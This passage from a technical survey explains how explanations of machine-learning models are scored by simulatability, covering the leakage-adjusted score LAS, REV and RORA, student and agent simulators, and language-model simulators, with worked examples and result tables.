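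Let x be the input, y the task model's output and e the explanation. Write c(x, e) = 1 if the simulator predicts y correctly from the input and the explanation, and 0 if it doesn't. Define c(x) and c(e) in the same way for predictions from the input alone and from the explanation alone. The calculation has four steps:

1. For each item, subtract the baseline: c(x, e) − c(x). The result is 1 if the explanation corrected a wrong prediction, −1 if it spoiled a right one, and 0 if it made no difference.
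2. Check for leakage. If c(e) = 1, the explanation alone was enough, and the item counts as leaking.
3. Average the results of step 1 separately for leaking items (LAS₁) and non-leaking items (LAS₀).
4. Take the mean of the two averages: LAS = (LAS₁ + LAS₀) / 2.

Suppose that 90 out of 100 items leak, and the simulator does as follows:

| Items | Number | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation | Gain in points |
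|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking | 90 | 60 | 90 | +33.3 |
| Not leaking | 10 | 6 | 5 | −10.0 |
| All | 100 | 66 | 95 | +29.0 |

The raw simulation gain is 29 points, but LAS is only (33.3 − 10.0) / 2 = 11.7. LAS weights the two groups equally, so the larger one can't determine the score by itself.

### Which explanations scored well

Hase and colleagues compared human-written explanations with those from four systems of two kinds. Reasoning systems write the explanation from the question alone, before choosing an answer, while rationalising systems write it after choosing, to support a particular answer.

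The systems also differ in whether they use the explanation to answer. In two of them, one model writes explanations and a second reads them before it answers. In the rationalising version, the first model writes an explanation for every possible answer, and the second scores each answer together with its explanation. In the other two systems, a single model learns both to answer and to explain, but it doesn't use the explanation to answer.

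The table gives each LAS score with the half-width of its 95% confidence interval, and the simulator's raw accuracy when it had both the input and the explanation. For human-written explanations, the simulator predicted people's answers.

| Source of explanations | e-SNLI: LAS | e-SNLI: accuracy | CoS-E: LAS | CoS-E: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.31 ± 1.97 | 98.36% | 14.73 ± 3.84 | 90.11% |
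| Two models, reasoning | 0.55 ± 0.87 | 93.87% | 3.76 ± 1.83 | 82.21% |
| Two models, rationalising | 6.74 ± 4.53 | 99.84% | 10.32 ± 3.39 | 88.53% |
| One model, reasoning | −15.83 ± 1.81 | 93.72% | −7.07 ± 3.59 | 81.05% |
| One model, rationalising | 4.34 ± 4.12 | 99.97% | −1.31 ± 4.04 | 92.31% |

Raw accuracy would have been misleading because, on CoS-E, it was highest for the single rationalising model, whose explanations did not help the simulator once Hase and colleagues adjusted for leakage. The two-model rationalising system scored close to the human-written explanations on both datasets.

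Rationalising systems did better than reasoning systems in every pairing. When the single reasoning model's explanations didn't leak, they tended to mislead the simulator. The two-model reasoning system's explanations leaked mostly on questions where the simulator could already guess the output.

Earlier researchers mostly evaluated free-text explanations with BLEU, which measures how closely a text matches the wording of a human-written one. On e-SNLI, all four systems had BLEU scores between 19 and 21 but LAS scores from −15.83 to 6.74, so an explanation can evidently resemble a person's without helping anyone predict the model.

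### Comparing the simulator with people

Three of the researchers made predictions in T5's place on 600 items to check whether T5 was a reasonable substitute for a person. Each item needed three predictions, one from the input, one from the explanation and one from both, and no researcher saw an item in more than one of these forms.

The researchers agreed with T5 about leakage on 468 items (78%). But they could predict the output from the explanation alone on 87 of the 214 items that T5 classed as not leaking. This error rate is serious because the non-leaking group supplies half of the score.

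T5 and the researchers agreed less about how much individual explanations helped, with a rank correlation of 0.29. In 159 cases the explanation turned T5's wrong prediction into a right one, but it did the same for the researchers in only 50 of them. The researchers could often answer from the question alone. The comparison is a little unfair to them, because T5 had trained on the task model's outputs and they hadn't.

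In a second study, Mechanical Turk workers rated explanations of 200 items from each dataset on a scale from 1 to 5. Their ratings did not correlate well with LAS. The best predictor of a high rating was whether T5 could guess the output from the explanation alone. Explanations that passed this test were rated about 0.2 to 0.3 points higher. People apparently like explanations that make the answer obvious, so explanations that leak the answer will tend to score better in studies that rely on ratings.

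### Training a model not to leak

Hase and colleagues also tried to train the single-model systems to write better explanations. They set this up as a game between the task model and the simulator. In the version that uses reinforcement learning, the task model's reward for an explanation is

r = α p(y | x, e) − (1 − α) p(y | e)

where p is the probability that the simulator gives to the task model's output. The first term rewards explanations that make the output predictable, and the second penalises those that give it away on their own. Hase and colleagues set α to 0.8.

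With three possible answers, an explanation that states the answer scores about 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. An explanation scores about 0.73 if the simulator gives the output a probability of 100% when it sees the explanation with the question, but only one in three when it sees the explanation alone. An explanation with no information scores about 0.41 if the simulator gives the output a probability of 60% from the question alone. The penalty therefore favours a good explanation over a leak, but a leak still scores much higher than an empty explanation.

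The results were modest. Reinforcement learning was unstable, and a second training method with a similar objective worked better. It reduced leakage by the single rationalising model on CoS-E from 85.58% to 75.21% and raised its LAS from −1.31 to 3.08, but the rise in LAS wasn't statistically significant. Only one of the method's four changes in LAS was significant, a rise from −15.83 to −10.08 for the single reasoning model on e-SNLI. Even that rise is doubtful, because the same system scored −5.55 and −4.66 when Hase and colleagues retrained it without the game from two other random starting points.

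### Weaknesses of LAS

A few items can change the score a lot. In the worked example, one more correct prediction in the group of ten would raise LAS from 11.7 to 16.7, while one fewer in the group of 90 would lower it by about half a point. This is a problem in practice when nearly all the explanations leak. On the e-SNLI development set, the single rationalising model's score was 2.70 with an interval of ±8.59, even though the set has almost 10,000 items.

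LAS also fails in extreme cases. Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020) note in *Evaluating Explanations* that it is undefined if every explanation leaks, because one of the two groups is empty. If all but one leak, LAS can be high even though the explanations are trivial. Suppose 99 out of 100 explanations just state the answer, and the simulator's accuracy on those items rises from 60% to 100%. If its prediction on the last item doesn't change, LAS is 20.

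The deeper problem in this example is that LAS doesn't remove the effect of the leak within the leaking group. The simulator predicts first from the input alone and then with an explanation that contains the answer, so the answer alone could produce the whole gain. In the worked example, the leaking group's gain of 33.3 points is exactly the share of items the simulator had first got wrong, and "the answer is exhaustion" would have produced the same gain as a careful explanation.

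Sia and colleagues found evidence of this in a version of e-SNLI in which the premise is an image. They gave an explanation generator only the label, without the image or the hypothesis, so it had nothing to base an explanation on. Its explanations still scored 0.068 on LAS, higher than the 0.047 for explanations from a generator that was also given the image and the hypothesis.

The score also depends on the simulator. When Hase and colleagues replaced T5 with another language model, RoBERTa, the score for human-written explanations on e-SNLI fell from 4.31 to −1.09 (±2.69). Sia and colleagues object that a measure of faithfulness shouldn't change when the task model and its explanations stay the same. Some items also count as leaking by chance, because with three possible answers, a simulator that gets no useful information from the explanation will still guess the output a third of the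 time. Hase and colleagues partly addressed this by sorting items into up to 100 levels of leakage, using the simulator's probabilities instead of its right and wrong answers. Scores typically changed by less than a point, so the cut-off seems to matter much less than the choice of simulator.

### What an explanation adds to the answer

Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022), in *REV*, change the baseline. They first combine the question and the answer into a vacuous statement b that explains nothing, such as "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator." One model predicts the answer y from b, and another predicts it from b and the explanation e. The score is

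REV = log p(y | e, b) − log p′(y | b)

where p and p′ are the probabilities that the two models give to y. If the explanation raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.8, REV is about 0.47. An explanation that only repeats the answer should earn nothing, because b already includes it.

On ECQA, a dataset which has the same kind of common-sense questions as CoS-E but better human-written explanations, LAS gave the vacuous statements quite high scores, while REV gave them low ones. REV also ranked four sources of explanations in the same order as Mechanical Turk workers did, whereas LAS reversed two of them.

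On e-SNLI, even human-written explanations had an average REV of only 0.08, compared with 0.79 on ECQA. Chen and colleagues attribute the low score to explanations that follow a template such as "A implies B". But their vacuous statements for e-SNLI also say that the premise implies or contradicts the hypothesis, which leaves little for any explanation to add. Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) make this objection more generally in *RORA*, and also found that an explanation that only restated the question had a REV of 0.436, higher than any score in their main comparisons.

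Jiang and colleagues try to make the evaluating model ignore the leak. They first train a model to predict the answer from the explanation alone, and identify the words it relies on most. This model is small, so it is unlikely to follow the reasoning and will depend on shortcuts. A second model then rewrites those words to suit each possible answer and leaves most of the rest alone. They train the evaluating model on all the versions, with a penalty that discourages it from using whatever differs between them. Their score, RORA, is the average increase in the log probability of the answer when this model reads the explanation as well as the question.

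They tested the three measures on ECQA and on StrategyQA, a set of true-or-false questions that take several steps to answer. The scales differ, so the scores in this table are comparable only within a column.

| Explanation | StrategyQA: LAS | StrategyQA: REV | StrategyQA: RORA | ECQA: LAS | ECQA: REV | ECQA: RORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 0.024 | −0.038 | 0.115 | 0.365 | 0.284 | 1.30 |
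| Human-written, plus the answer | undefined | 0.145 | 0.119 | 0.373 | 0.271 | 1.33 |
| Vacuous statement | 0.131 | −0.005 | 0.043 | 0.425 | 0.013 | 0.325 |
| The answer only | undefined | 0.147 | 0.038 | 0.506 | −0.010 | 0.025 |

A good measure should give the first two rows similar scores and rank both well above the last two. RORA does this on both datasets, but REV does it only on ECQA. LAS ranks the human-written explanations last on ECQA and gives its highest score to the bare answer.

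RORA's scores also correlated better with Mechanical Turk workers' judgments of individual explanations (0.36) than REV's did (0.05). The workers rated how much an explanation added beyond the question and answer, which is what RORA is meant to measure. RORA doesn't check whether explanations are true, and its scores fall towards zero if the penalty is too strong.

Neither REV nor RORA directly measures simulatability. Chen and colleagues trained their evaluating models on correct answers and human-written explanations, and Jiang and colleagues had language models write explanations for answers they were given. A high score means that an explanation supports an answer with new information, but an observer may still not be able to predict what the task model will do.

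A very simple reason may also be impossible to distinguish from a leak. Suppose the bank's network refuses everyone who earns less than $40,000, and the explanation of one refusal is that the applicant's income is below this limit. The loan officer can work out the output from the explanation alone, so LAS would class the explanation as leaking. RORA might also mark it as a leak, because its small model could learn that "below" always goes with refusals. Yet the explanation is complete and correct. Although it is no more useful than "the network refused" for predicting this applicant's result, it is far more useful for predicting the next applicant's.

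Pruthi and colleagues therefore provide explanations only while the observer is learning and withhold them during the test. This is necessary even if the explanations only point to parts of the input, because highlighted words can also leak the answer. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) uses only explanations of this type, on the grounds that they contain no additional information. Pruthi and colleagues demonstrated the leak by highlighting the first tenth of each film review if the model's output was positive and the second tenth if it was negative. Anyone who knew this code could tell every output from the highlights. When they trained automated simulators with these highlights and tested them without, the simulators did worse than those trained without explanations in 11 of 14 comparisons. Withholding explanations during the test can also work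 for free-text rationales, but only if they are general enough to apply to other inputs.

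## Can a trained model take the place of the human observer?

People who see explanations only while learning need enough examples to learn something that carries over to new inputs. A loan officer might study a few dozen past decisions in an afternoon, while a model can train on thousands, and training another copy for each new kind of explanation takes little effort. Pruthi and colleagues therefore used trained models, which they call students, as their main observers. Hase and colleagues had already used a trained simulator to calculate LAS, but that simulator was given the explanations during the test.

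### Students that learn from explanations

Pruthi and colleagues compare a student model to a graduate school applicant who studies earlier applications and the admission committee's decisions on them. The committee's comments are useful if they help the applicant predict later decisions. The comment "We received far too many applications" reveals that an application was rejected but doesn't help predict who will be rejected next.

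Let D be a set of inputs with the task model's outputs, and E the same set with explanations added. The researchers train one student on D and another on E, then test both on new inputs without explanations. The value of the explanations is

A(S_E) − A(S_D)

where A is a student's simulation accuracy. This is simulation gain measured on two separate students, so practice on the test questions can't account for any of it.

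An explanation that listed all of the task model's weights could get a perfect score, because the student could copy the weights. Pruthi and colleagues therefore allowed only explanations that people can read, such as highlighted words, and used several types of student.

They taught the student with highlights in two ways. The first uses attention weights, the numbers that determine how much each word contributes to a network's later calculations. During training, the student is penalized for putting weight on words that aren't highlighted. The second gives the student the extra task of predicting the highlights.

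To check that students can learn this way, the researchers first used film reviews in which people had marked the passages that supported their verdicts. A student trained on 600 reviews predicted these verdicts 75.5% of the time without the marks and 81.5% when it learned from them through its attention. With 1,200 reviews, the gain shrank from 6 points to 2.9. Students did worse as the researchers randomly removed more of the marks.

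They then explained a BERT classifier that was 93.5% accurate on film reviews. Each explanation method highlighted a tenth of the words in every review. The table gives simulation accuracy for two students, another BERT model and a BiLSTM (an older type of network that reads a text word by word in both directions). Both learned from the highlights through their attention. The "position code" gives away each output by where the highlights fall.

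| Highlights in training | BERT, 1,000 reviews | BERT, 2,000 reviews | BiLSTM, 1,000 reviews | BiLSTM, 2,000 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.5% | 92.6% | 78.2% | 82.1% |
| Random words | 90.6% | 92.4% | 78.2% | 82.2% |
| Position code | 82.8% | 88.3% | 68.0% | 72.4% |
| LIME | 91.3% | 92.6% | 79.5% | 83.7% |
| Integrated gradients | 92.6% | 93.6% | 80.8% | 85.5% |
| The task model's attention | 93.9% | 95.2% | 81.1% | 84.6% |

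A BERT student trained on 1,000 reviews with attention highlights did about as well as one trained on 4,000 reviews without any (93.6%). A student with enough examples eventually learns most of this anyway, so the explanations here mainly help by speeding up learning.

Students that learn through their attention could have an unfair advantage when the explanations also come from attention. Pruthi and colleagues answer this objection with a BiLSTM student that has no attention and learned by predicting the highlights. With 4,000 reviews, attention highlights raised its accuracy from 71.1% to 78.1%. But random highlights raised it to 75.8% and the position code to 77.4%, so most of that gain can't have come from what the highlights revealed about the task model. The results with 8,000 reviews support their answer better, because random highlights account for a smaller share of the gain. Accuracy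 was 85.1% without highlights, 86.4% with random ones and 88.3% with attention highlights.

Different students ranked the explanation methods similarly but not identically. Over 21 pairs of students and teaching methods, the average rank correlation (Kendall's τ) was 0.52, so two students would agree on which of two explanation methods is better roughly three times out of four. Changing settings such as the size of a BiLSTM student made little difference, with an average correlation of 0.95.

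Pruthi and colleagues also ran the experiment with 30 crowd workers, who read 40 reviews with highlights and then predicted the classifier's output for 20 without highlights. Half of the reviews were ones the classifier had got wrong. Workers who had seen LIME's highlights were right 68% of the time, compared with 69% for attention highlights and 75% for random ones. If each group had ten people, the gap between 68% and 75% is about 1.5 standard errors, even before allowing for differences between people. So random highlights probably weren't better, but the study provides no evidence that the method that did best with trained students also helps people.

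### Explanations designed for the student

If a student's accuracy measures the quality of an explanation, researchers can also train the explanation method to raise that accuracy. Treviso and Martins did this in *The Explanation Game* (2020), where the student predicts the task model's output from the explanation. *Learning to Scaffold* (Fernandes, Treviso and colleagues, 2022) reports that this sometimes produced useless explanations. The method would select only punctuation marks or very common words, which served as a code for the answer.

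Fernandes and colleagues avoid this by combining the idea with Pruthi and colleagues' test. Training alternates between two steps:

1. The student learns to match the task model's outputs and explanations on a set of examples.
2. The explanation method changes in whatever way would most improve the student's predictions on new inputs without explanations.

The task model stays the same. The explanation method can change only how it combines the task model's attention heads, which are separate sets of attention weights. The method learns a weight for each of the film-review model's 48 heads, and most of these weights are zero.

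With 500 training reviews, students predicted 81.7% of the task model's outputs without explanations, 84.8% with the best existing explanation method, and 91.5% with the learned explanations. With 2,000 reviews, the learned explanations (92.8%) were only slightly ahead of ordinary attention from the model's last layer (91.5%). The gains were smaller for an image classifier, where the students' accuracy rose from 81.2% to 83.1% with 2,250 images and from 85.2% to 86.0% with 9,000. Every student produced its own explanations from attention, which may have made explanations based on gradients harder to learn from.

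These film-review results have another weakness. The task model classified 91% of the reviews correctly, so a student could predict 91% of its outputs just by judging every review correctly. Highlighting words like "dreadful" and "superb" may just help a student with 500 examples learn what a bad review looks like. The automated tests by Pruthi and colleagues, who balanced right and wrong outputs only in their study with people, have the same weakness.

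Fernandes and colleagues also compared the learned highlights with words that people had marked in film reviews. In the learned highlights, a marked word got a higher weight than an unmarked one 73% of the time, compared with 53% for integrated gradients and 68% for the plain average of all attention heads. For images, three volunteers ranked four kinds of explanation by how closely each matched their own reasons, and the learned ones came first. These results show that the explanations are plausible, but nobody tested whether they helped people predict the model. Fernandes and colleagues advise caution about judging explanations by simulatability alone.

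### Simulators that see what people would see

*Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (Chen, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) proposes using trained simulators more modestly, to choose which explanations are worth testing on people. Its method, SimEvals, trains a model (the "agent") on the same information a participant would get, including the explanation for each test question. The agent's accuracy shows how well the answers can be worked out from that information.

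Chen and colleagues tried this on three tasks. In the first, the agent had to predict the output of a classifier for census records. The human figures for this task come from Hase and Bansal's experiment. In the second, the agent had to say whether a model's output would rise if one feature increased. In the third, it had to say whether a model's training data contained a particular error. For each of the last two tasks, Chen and colleagues recruited 80 Mechanical Turk workers, 20 per condition. Each worker answered 15 practice questions with feedback and then 15 test questions.

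SHAP explanations divide a model's output among its features. Like the pneumonia model that Murdoch and colleagues describe, a GAM (generalised additive model) adds up a separate curve for each feature.

| Task | Information | Agent | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the output (16 training examples) | LIME | 94.2% | 81.9% ± 8.8 |
| | Anchors | 89.2% | 75.8% ± 8.5 |
| | No explanation | 82.3% | 70.7% ± 6.9 |
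| Will the output rise? (16 training examples) | LIME | 94.5% | 69.4% ± 12.4 |
| | SHAP | 52.5% | 41.4% ± 6.1 |
| | GAM | 53.5% | 45.7% ± 7.2 |
| | No explanation | 55.6% | 48.6% ± 5.6 |
| Is there an error in the data? (1,000 records per question) | SHAP | 100% | 67.4% ± 11.5 |
| | GAM | 100% | 64.4% ± 7.2 |
| | LIME | 75.9% | 48.0% ± 5.4 |
| | Model's outputs only | 67.3% | 40.7% ± 5.2 |

On the first task, the agent and the people rank LIME, anchors and no explanation in the same order. This is weak support for SimEvals, because the human intervals overlap and two random orderings of three items agree one time in six. The tasks also differed. Hase and Bansal's census figures combine their forward and counterfactual tests, and in the forward test people never saw explanations for the inputs they had to predict, while the agent always did. With LIME and 100 training examples, the agent reached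 100% accuracy, as we would expect if it had learned to add up LIME's weights, since their total reveals the output.

The other two comparisons are more convincing because people and agents had the same information. In the second task, the model's output depended on two features, and increasing one of them could raise or lower the output, depending on the input. Every question used a different model so that nobody could memorise the pattern. LIME's weight for a feature describes the slope near the input, which almost gives the answer. A SHAP score measures how much the feature contributes to the current output, so it can be positive even when increasing the feature would lower the output. People did significantly better with LIME than with anything else.

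For the third task, Chen and colleagues replaced the ages of some high earners in the training data with the average age, 38. SHAP and GAM helped both agents and people detect this, while LIME did not significantly help people. So the explanation that works best for one question can work poorly for another.

Chen and colleagues say that researchers should trust only large differences between agents, and that an agent's accuracy doesn't predict how accurate people will be. With LIME in the second task, the agent was right 94.5% of the time after 16 examples, while human workers were right 69.4% of the time after 15. The information was available to both, but only some workers learned how to use it.

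### Language models as simulators

A trained agent starts with almost no knowledge of the subject, and researchers have to convert each explanation into numbers it can process. A language model needs no further training and can read the explanation as a person would, with examples and instructions in its prompt. Researchers can therefore easily test many explanations at once, but the language model's predictions also draw on knowledge from its earlier training.

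*ALMANACS* (2023) is a fully automated benchmark of this kind. It compared four types of explanation (attention, integrated gradients, written rationales, and counterfactual explanations) for two language models, flan-alpaca-gpt4-xl and vicuna-7b. Averaged over all topics, no type of explanation led to better predictions than a control without explanations. This may be because the explanations contained nothing useful, or because the simulator failed to use what they contained.

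*ConSim* tests concept explanations. To produce one, the researchers divide the task model's internal activity into directions, describe each direction by the words that activate it most strongly, and calculate how much each of these concepts counts towards each class. For a classifier that predicts people's occupations from short biographies, the concept "D.D.S., Dentistry, teeth" might count towards "dentist".

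The simulator reads a description of the task. It usually also sees 20 example texts with the task model's outputs, and in some conditions the concepts. It then predicts the outputs for 20 new texts. The researchers choose the 40 texts so that the task model is wrong about half of them. They found that concepts from sparse autoencoders, which rebuild a model's activity from a few active units at a time, were among the most helpful. Concepts from principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which the activity varies most, were worse than no explanation.

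In some conditions, *ConSim* also replaces the class names with labels like "Class_0" and "Class_1". The simulator then has to infer from the examples or the explanations which label means "dentist", so identifying the person's job from a biography isn't enough to answer.

### Getting the answers without the explanations

In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026), Poché, Jourdan and colleagues repeated the *ConSim* experiments with new task models and simulators. They used six datasets covering occupations, film reviews, news topics and emotions, and ran each test with 50 random selections of texts. They added two kinds of explanation, LIME's word weights and rationales written by a language model. Their main simulator was Qwen-3.5-9B, and they repeated the central comparisons with Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-4-12B and Phi-4.

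The broad ranking of concept methods stayed the same, with sparse autoencoders first and PCA near the bottom. But when the simulators could see the class names, explanations made little difference. For Qwen, Gemma and Phi, concepts generally raised accuracy by one to three percentage points over the matching prompt without explanations. LIME's weights helped significantly only with Qwen, and rationales didn't reliably help any of the three. Llama, the weakest of the four, mostly did worse with explanations.

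The simulator scored above 70% on several datasets when its prompt contained only the task description and the class names, with no examples, outputs or explanations. Balancing the texts should have made this difficult. Suppose the task model labels 50 of 100 texts correctly. A simulator that always gives the true label matches the task model on those 50 and scores 50%. To score 70%, it must also match at least 20 of the 50 errors, or 40%, even if it matches all 50 correct outputs. If it matches only 45 of the correct outputs, it must match half of the errors.

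So the simulators were often making the same mistakes as the task model, without any information about it. This can happen when a text points towards the wrong answer. If a surgeon's biography is mostly about seeing patients in a clinic, two models may both answer "physician". Poché and colleagues also chose occupations and emotions that the task model often confused, and a simulator may well find the same ones hard to tell apart. Hase and Bansal's balancing corrects for an observer who knows the right answers, but not for one who tends to make the same errors as the task model.

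On film reviews from IMDB, by contrast, the simulators solved the task themselves. Given only the class names, every simulator gave the true label more than 90% of the time and matched the task model on only about half of the balanced texts. Explanations did little to change this.

Poché and colleagues propose a shortcut hypothesis to explain both patterns: a simulator's predictions depend mostly on what it already knows about the task, and explanations change them only slightly. Several other results support this:

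- Predictions under different prompts, including the one with only class names, agreed 77% to 90% of the time on average.
- Two very different descriptions of the same classes led to the same score. For a choice between dentist, physician and surgeon, one method's main concept for "dentist" was "D.D.S., Dentistry, teeth", while another's was "Scholarship, Ph.D., Professor", which counted against the class. Both averaged 71.2%.
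- Explanations helped most clearly with emotions that are hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance, where the simulator's own knowledge was less useful.
- Telling the simulator to reproduce another classifier's output, even when it disagreed, generally lowered its scores.

Poché and colleagues say that this doesn't prove the simulators ignored the explanations. A simulator might have kept its answer because the explanation supported it. The explanations might also have contained too little information to change any prediction. But the hypothesis explains why such different explanations, read by three different simulators, all had such small effects. It could also explain the null result in *ALMANACS*, though nobody has tested that.

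### When the class names are hidden

Hiding the class names removes this shortcut but creates another. Poché and colleagues demonstrated the new shortcut with a baseline they call classes-as-concepts, in which the only concept for each class is the class's own name. When the simulator can already see the names, the explanation is just that the model answers "surgeon" because of the concept "surgeon". As expected, it raised the average score in that setting by only 0.2 points over no explanation.

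When the simulator sees only "Class_0", the same explanation reveals that Class_0 means "surgeon", so the simulator can again classify surgeons on its own. This baseline beat every concept method, scoring on average 2.2 points higher than the sparse autoencoder and 13.8 points higher than no explanation.

These figures put the sparse autoencoder's concepts about 11.6 points above no explanation, but an explanation with no information about how the task model decides scored even higher. "D.D.S., Dentistry, teeth" also lets the simulator work out which label means "dentist", so the whole 11.6 points could come from that. The concepts may contain other useful information, but this test can't measure its effect separately. Removing class names from the explanations wouldn't solve the problem, because synonyms and related words also reveal what the labels mean.

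The problem resembles the leakage in free-text rationales, except that the explanation reveals the meaning of a label instead of a particular answer. *ConSim* has this problem even though it never shows explanations for the texts it tests, so withholding them at test time doesn't prevent it.

Poché and colleagues make five recommendations for automated tests:

- Include more of the task model's errors, so that scores depend more on behaviour specific to that model.
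- Include a baseline that only reveals the labels, such as classes-as-concepts.
- Use several simulators, report the results for each, and prefer more capable ones.
- Repeat the test with enough random selections of examples to get stable estimates, and report the size of each effect as well as its significance.
- Choose new or difficult tasks that the simulator can't solve from what it already knows.

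The label-revealing baseline is probably the most useful of these, because it takes little effort and would have exposed the problem in earlier experiments. Adding errors is of limited help, since simulators scored above 70% even when half of the texts were errors. The third and fifth recommendations also partly conflict, because a more capable simulator can make better use of an explanation but can also solve more tasks without one.

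These results come from simulators with at most 15 billion parameters. The simulators answered without reasoning first, and they had very likely seen the tasks in training. Larger models might be better at following the instruction to imitate a classifier. They might also be better at guessing where a classifier will go wrong, which would raise the score without explanations even further.

### Choosing explanations to test on people

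The choice of automated simulator can change which explanation looks best. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* compared a language model that reads explanations in its prompt with smaller student models that learn from the task model's answers, with or without its explanations. For explanations that put feature weights into template sentences, the gains under the two approaches had a weak or even negative rank correlation. The language model's score measures whether an explanation helps with the current question, while the student's score measures whether explanations teach something that lasts after training. Researchers should therefore choose the simulator whose task is closer to what people will have to do.

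An automated test can then save a lot of money. By the earlier estimate, testing five kinds of explanation on people would cost the bank $13,200. If trained agents show that only two of the five contain much information about the network's outputs, testing those two against a control group would cost $6,600. Chen and colleagues' second and third tasks suggest that such screening can work when the differences between explanations are large.

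The bank might still discard a good explanation. An agent trained on numbers hasn't learned that "self-employed" and "freelance" mean nearly the same thing, so it could miss a pattern that an officer would see at once. A language model has learned this, but it may answer from what it learned in training and barely use the explanation. A low score from either is a reason to try another type of simulator before ruling the explanation out.

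Once the bank has checked for leaks and shortcuts, a high score shows that the explanation contains information about how the network behaves. The bank can rank its explanations by this score, but it can't conclude that officers will predict the network any better. An agent can add up 30 decimal weights without error and remember thousands of examples, while an officer may look only at the two longest bars on a chart. If the agent does well with an explanation and the officers don't, the bank might present the same information more simply and test the officers again before rejecting the explanation.

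## Which edited inputs should an explanation be tested on?

Suppose the bank's network refuses an applicant, and the explanation is that his income is below $40,000. If a researcher edits only the income on his application, officers who have read the explanation will probably predict the new result well. If she edits only the length of his employment, the explanation won't help them predict it. The scores could be very different even though the network, the officers and the explanation are the same in both tests.

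### Generality and precision

Chen and colleagues, in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, based the edited inputs on the explanation. A task model, either GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, answered a yes-or-no question from StrategyQA and explained its answer. The same two models then read the question, answer and explanation and wrote ten follow-up questions whose answers a reader of the explanation should be able to predict. Three Mechanical Turk workers tried to predict the task model's answer to each follow-up question, but could also answer that they couldn't tell. Only the questions with a prediction counted.

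Each explanation then gets two scores:

generality = 1 − average similarity between pairs of predictable questions

precision = correct predictions / predictable questions

The conference presentation by Chen and colleagues compares two explanations, "Humans do not consume meat" and "Muslims do not consume meat". The first lets a reader predict the model's answers about Christians, Americans and children, while the second covers only Muslims. If the model answers "no" every time, both explanations have perfect precision, even though both claims are false, but the first has higher generality. Without the generality score, an explanation could do very well while covering almost nothing, like an anchor that applies to few records.

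The measures of similarity are fairly crude. One counts the words that two questions share and divides by the number of different words in both, ignoring words like "do". "Do Christians consume meat?" and "Do Americans consume meat?" share two words out of four, so their generality is 0.5. "Do Muslims consume beef?" and "Do Muslims consume lamb?" also get 0.5, although this pair is much less varied.

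People also disagree about what an explanation lets them predict. In one example, the model explains that a monkey wouldn't outlive a human because monkeys live for about 20 years and humans for about 80. Some annotators thought this was enough to predict the answer to "Can turtles outlive sharks?", since the model evidently compares lifespans. Others pointed out that the explanation doesn't give the lifespan of turtles or sharks. Chen and colleagues told annotators to predict an answer only if the explanation, combined with common sense, implied one. Even so, agreement was only moderate, and annotators could predict an answer to only about 59% of the questions.

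The precision figures are mainly of historical interest because newer models have replaced GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. For GPT-3.5, precision was about 77% with either chains of thought or post hoc explanations. For GPT-4, it was 81.1% with chains of thought and 83.9% with post hoc explanations. Guessing would give 50%, but nobody made predictions without the explanations, so the study can't show how much they helped. The content of the explanations did affect precision, which fell from 83.4% to 38.2% when Chen and colleagues made a model justify the answer it had rejected.

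They also asked people to rate each explanation's plausibility, meaning how factually correct and coherent it was. Among the four explanations for each question, one of each type from each model, these ratings had almost no correlation with precision (0.012). Noise in the ratings is unlikely to be the whole reason, because different annotators' ratings had a correlation of 0.388 with each other. Chen and colleagues conclude that training models to produce explanations people approve of may not make the models easier to predict.

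This design makes explanations hard to compare, because each one gets its own test questions. If one explanation has a precision of 90% and another 80%, the first may have been tested on easier questions. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on the questions the language models wrote, and say that users and developers should choose the kinds of question they care about.

### Explanations of long answers

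*Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* applies the same two measures to news summaries and medical suggestions. Nobody can predict the exact wording of a summary, so GPT-4 Turbo split each explanation into units of content. An edited input was usable if it contained every unit, and precision was the share of units that appeared in the model's new output. For example, if an explanation mentions a key event, a date and a quote, and the summary of another article includes only the event and the date, precision is two thirds. For medical questions, GPT-4 Turbo separated the patient's details, which had to appear in the new question, from the suggestions, which had to appear in the new answer.

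| Task | Explanation | Generality | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | Chain of thought | 0.52 | 0.81 |
| News summaries | Post hoc | 0.49 | 0.89 |
| Medical suggestions | Chain of thought | 0.20 | 0.51 |
| Medical suggestions | Post hoc | 0.26 | 0.59 |

These scores come from human annotators judging GPT-4 Turbo's explanations. A larger automated comparison of three other models gave a precision of 0.66 to 0.93 for summaries and 0.46 to 0.66 for medical suggestions. The researchers suggest that language models may explain themselves better on tasks that need a skill than on those that need knowledge.

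The difference may be due as much to the test as to the models. The prompt for summaries called for abstract explanations and included a warning that specific ones would be heavily penalized. "The summary should include the key event" applies to nearly every news article, and almost any competent summary would satisfy it. High precision on such units therefore reveals little about a particular model.

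The medical test also worked less well. GPT-4 Turbo correctly split 96% of the summary explanations but only 57% of the medical ones, and 74 of its 76 edited articles were usable, compared with 52 of its 90 edited medical questions. Even a usable question can test an explanation unfairly. In one example from the paper, a patient has chest pain when exercising, and the edited question adds that he recently started taking a high-caffeine supplement. The edited question could count as usable because it keeps all the original details. But a sensible model will now advise him to stop taking the supplement, and the explanation loses points because the advice has changed.

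### Seven ways to change a question

The clearest evidence that the edits matter comes from Hong and Roth, who compared seven ways of writing follow-up questions for StrategyQA. In three of them, a language model wrote the follow-up after seeing the original question and the task model's yes-or-no answer. The other four make a particular kind of change:

- A presupposition flip changes an assumption. One original question asks whether Dustin Hoffman's Oscars could replace the pins in a bowling alley. The follow-up supposes that the Oscars had the size, shape and weight of bowling pins.
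- Contextualisation adds one or two relevant facts to the question.
- Lexical substitution replaces the key term with a related one, such as "car" with "sports car".
- Scalar adjustment makes a word stronger or weaker, such as "all birds" to "some birds".

Hong and Roth used two language models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and the stronger GPT-4.1, as automated simulators, which they call judges. On average, explanations raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's score by about 30 percentage points and GPT-4.1's by about 15. Chains of thought and post hoc explanations did about equally well.

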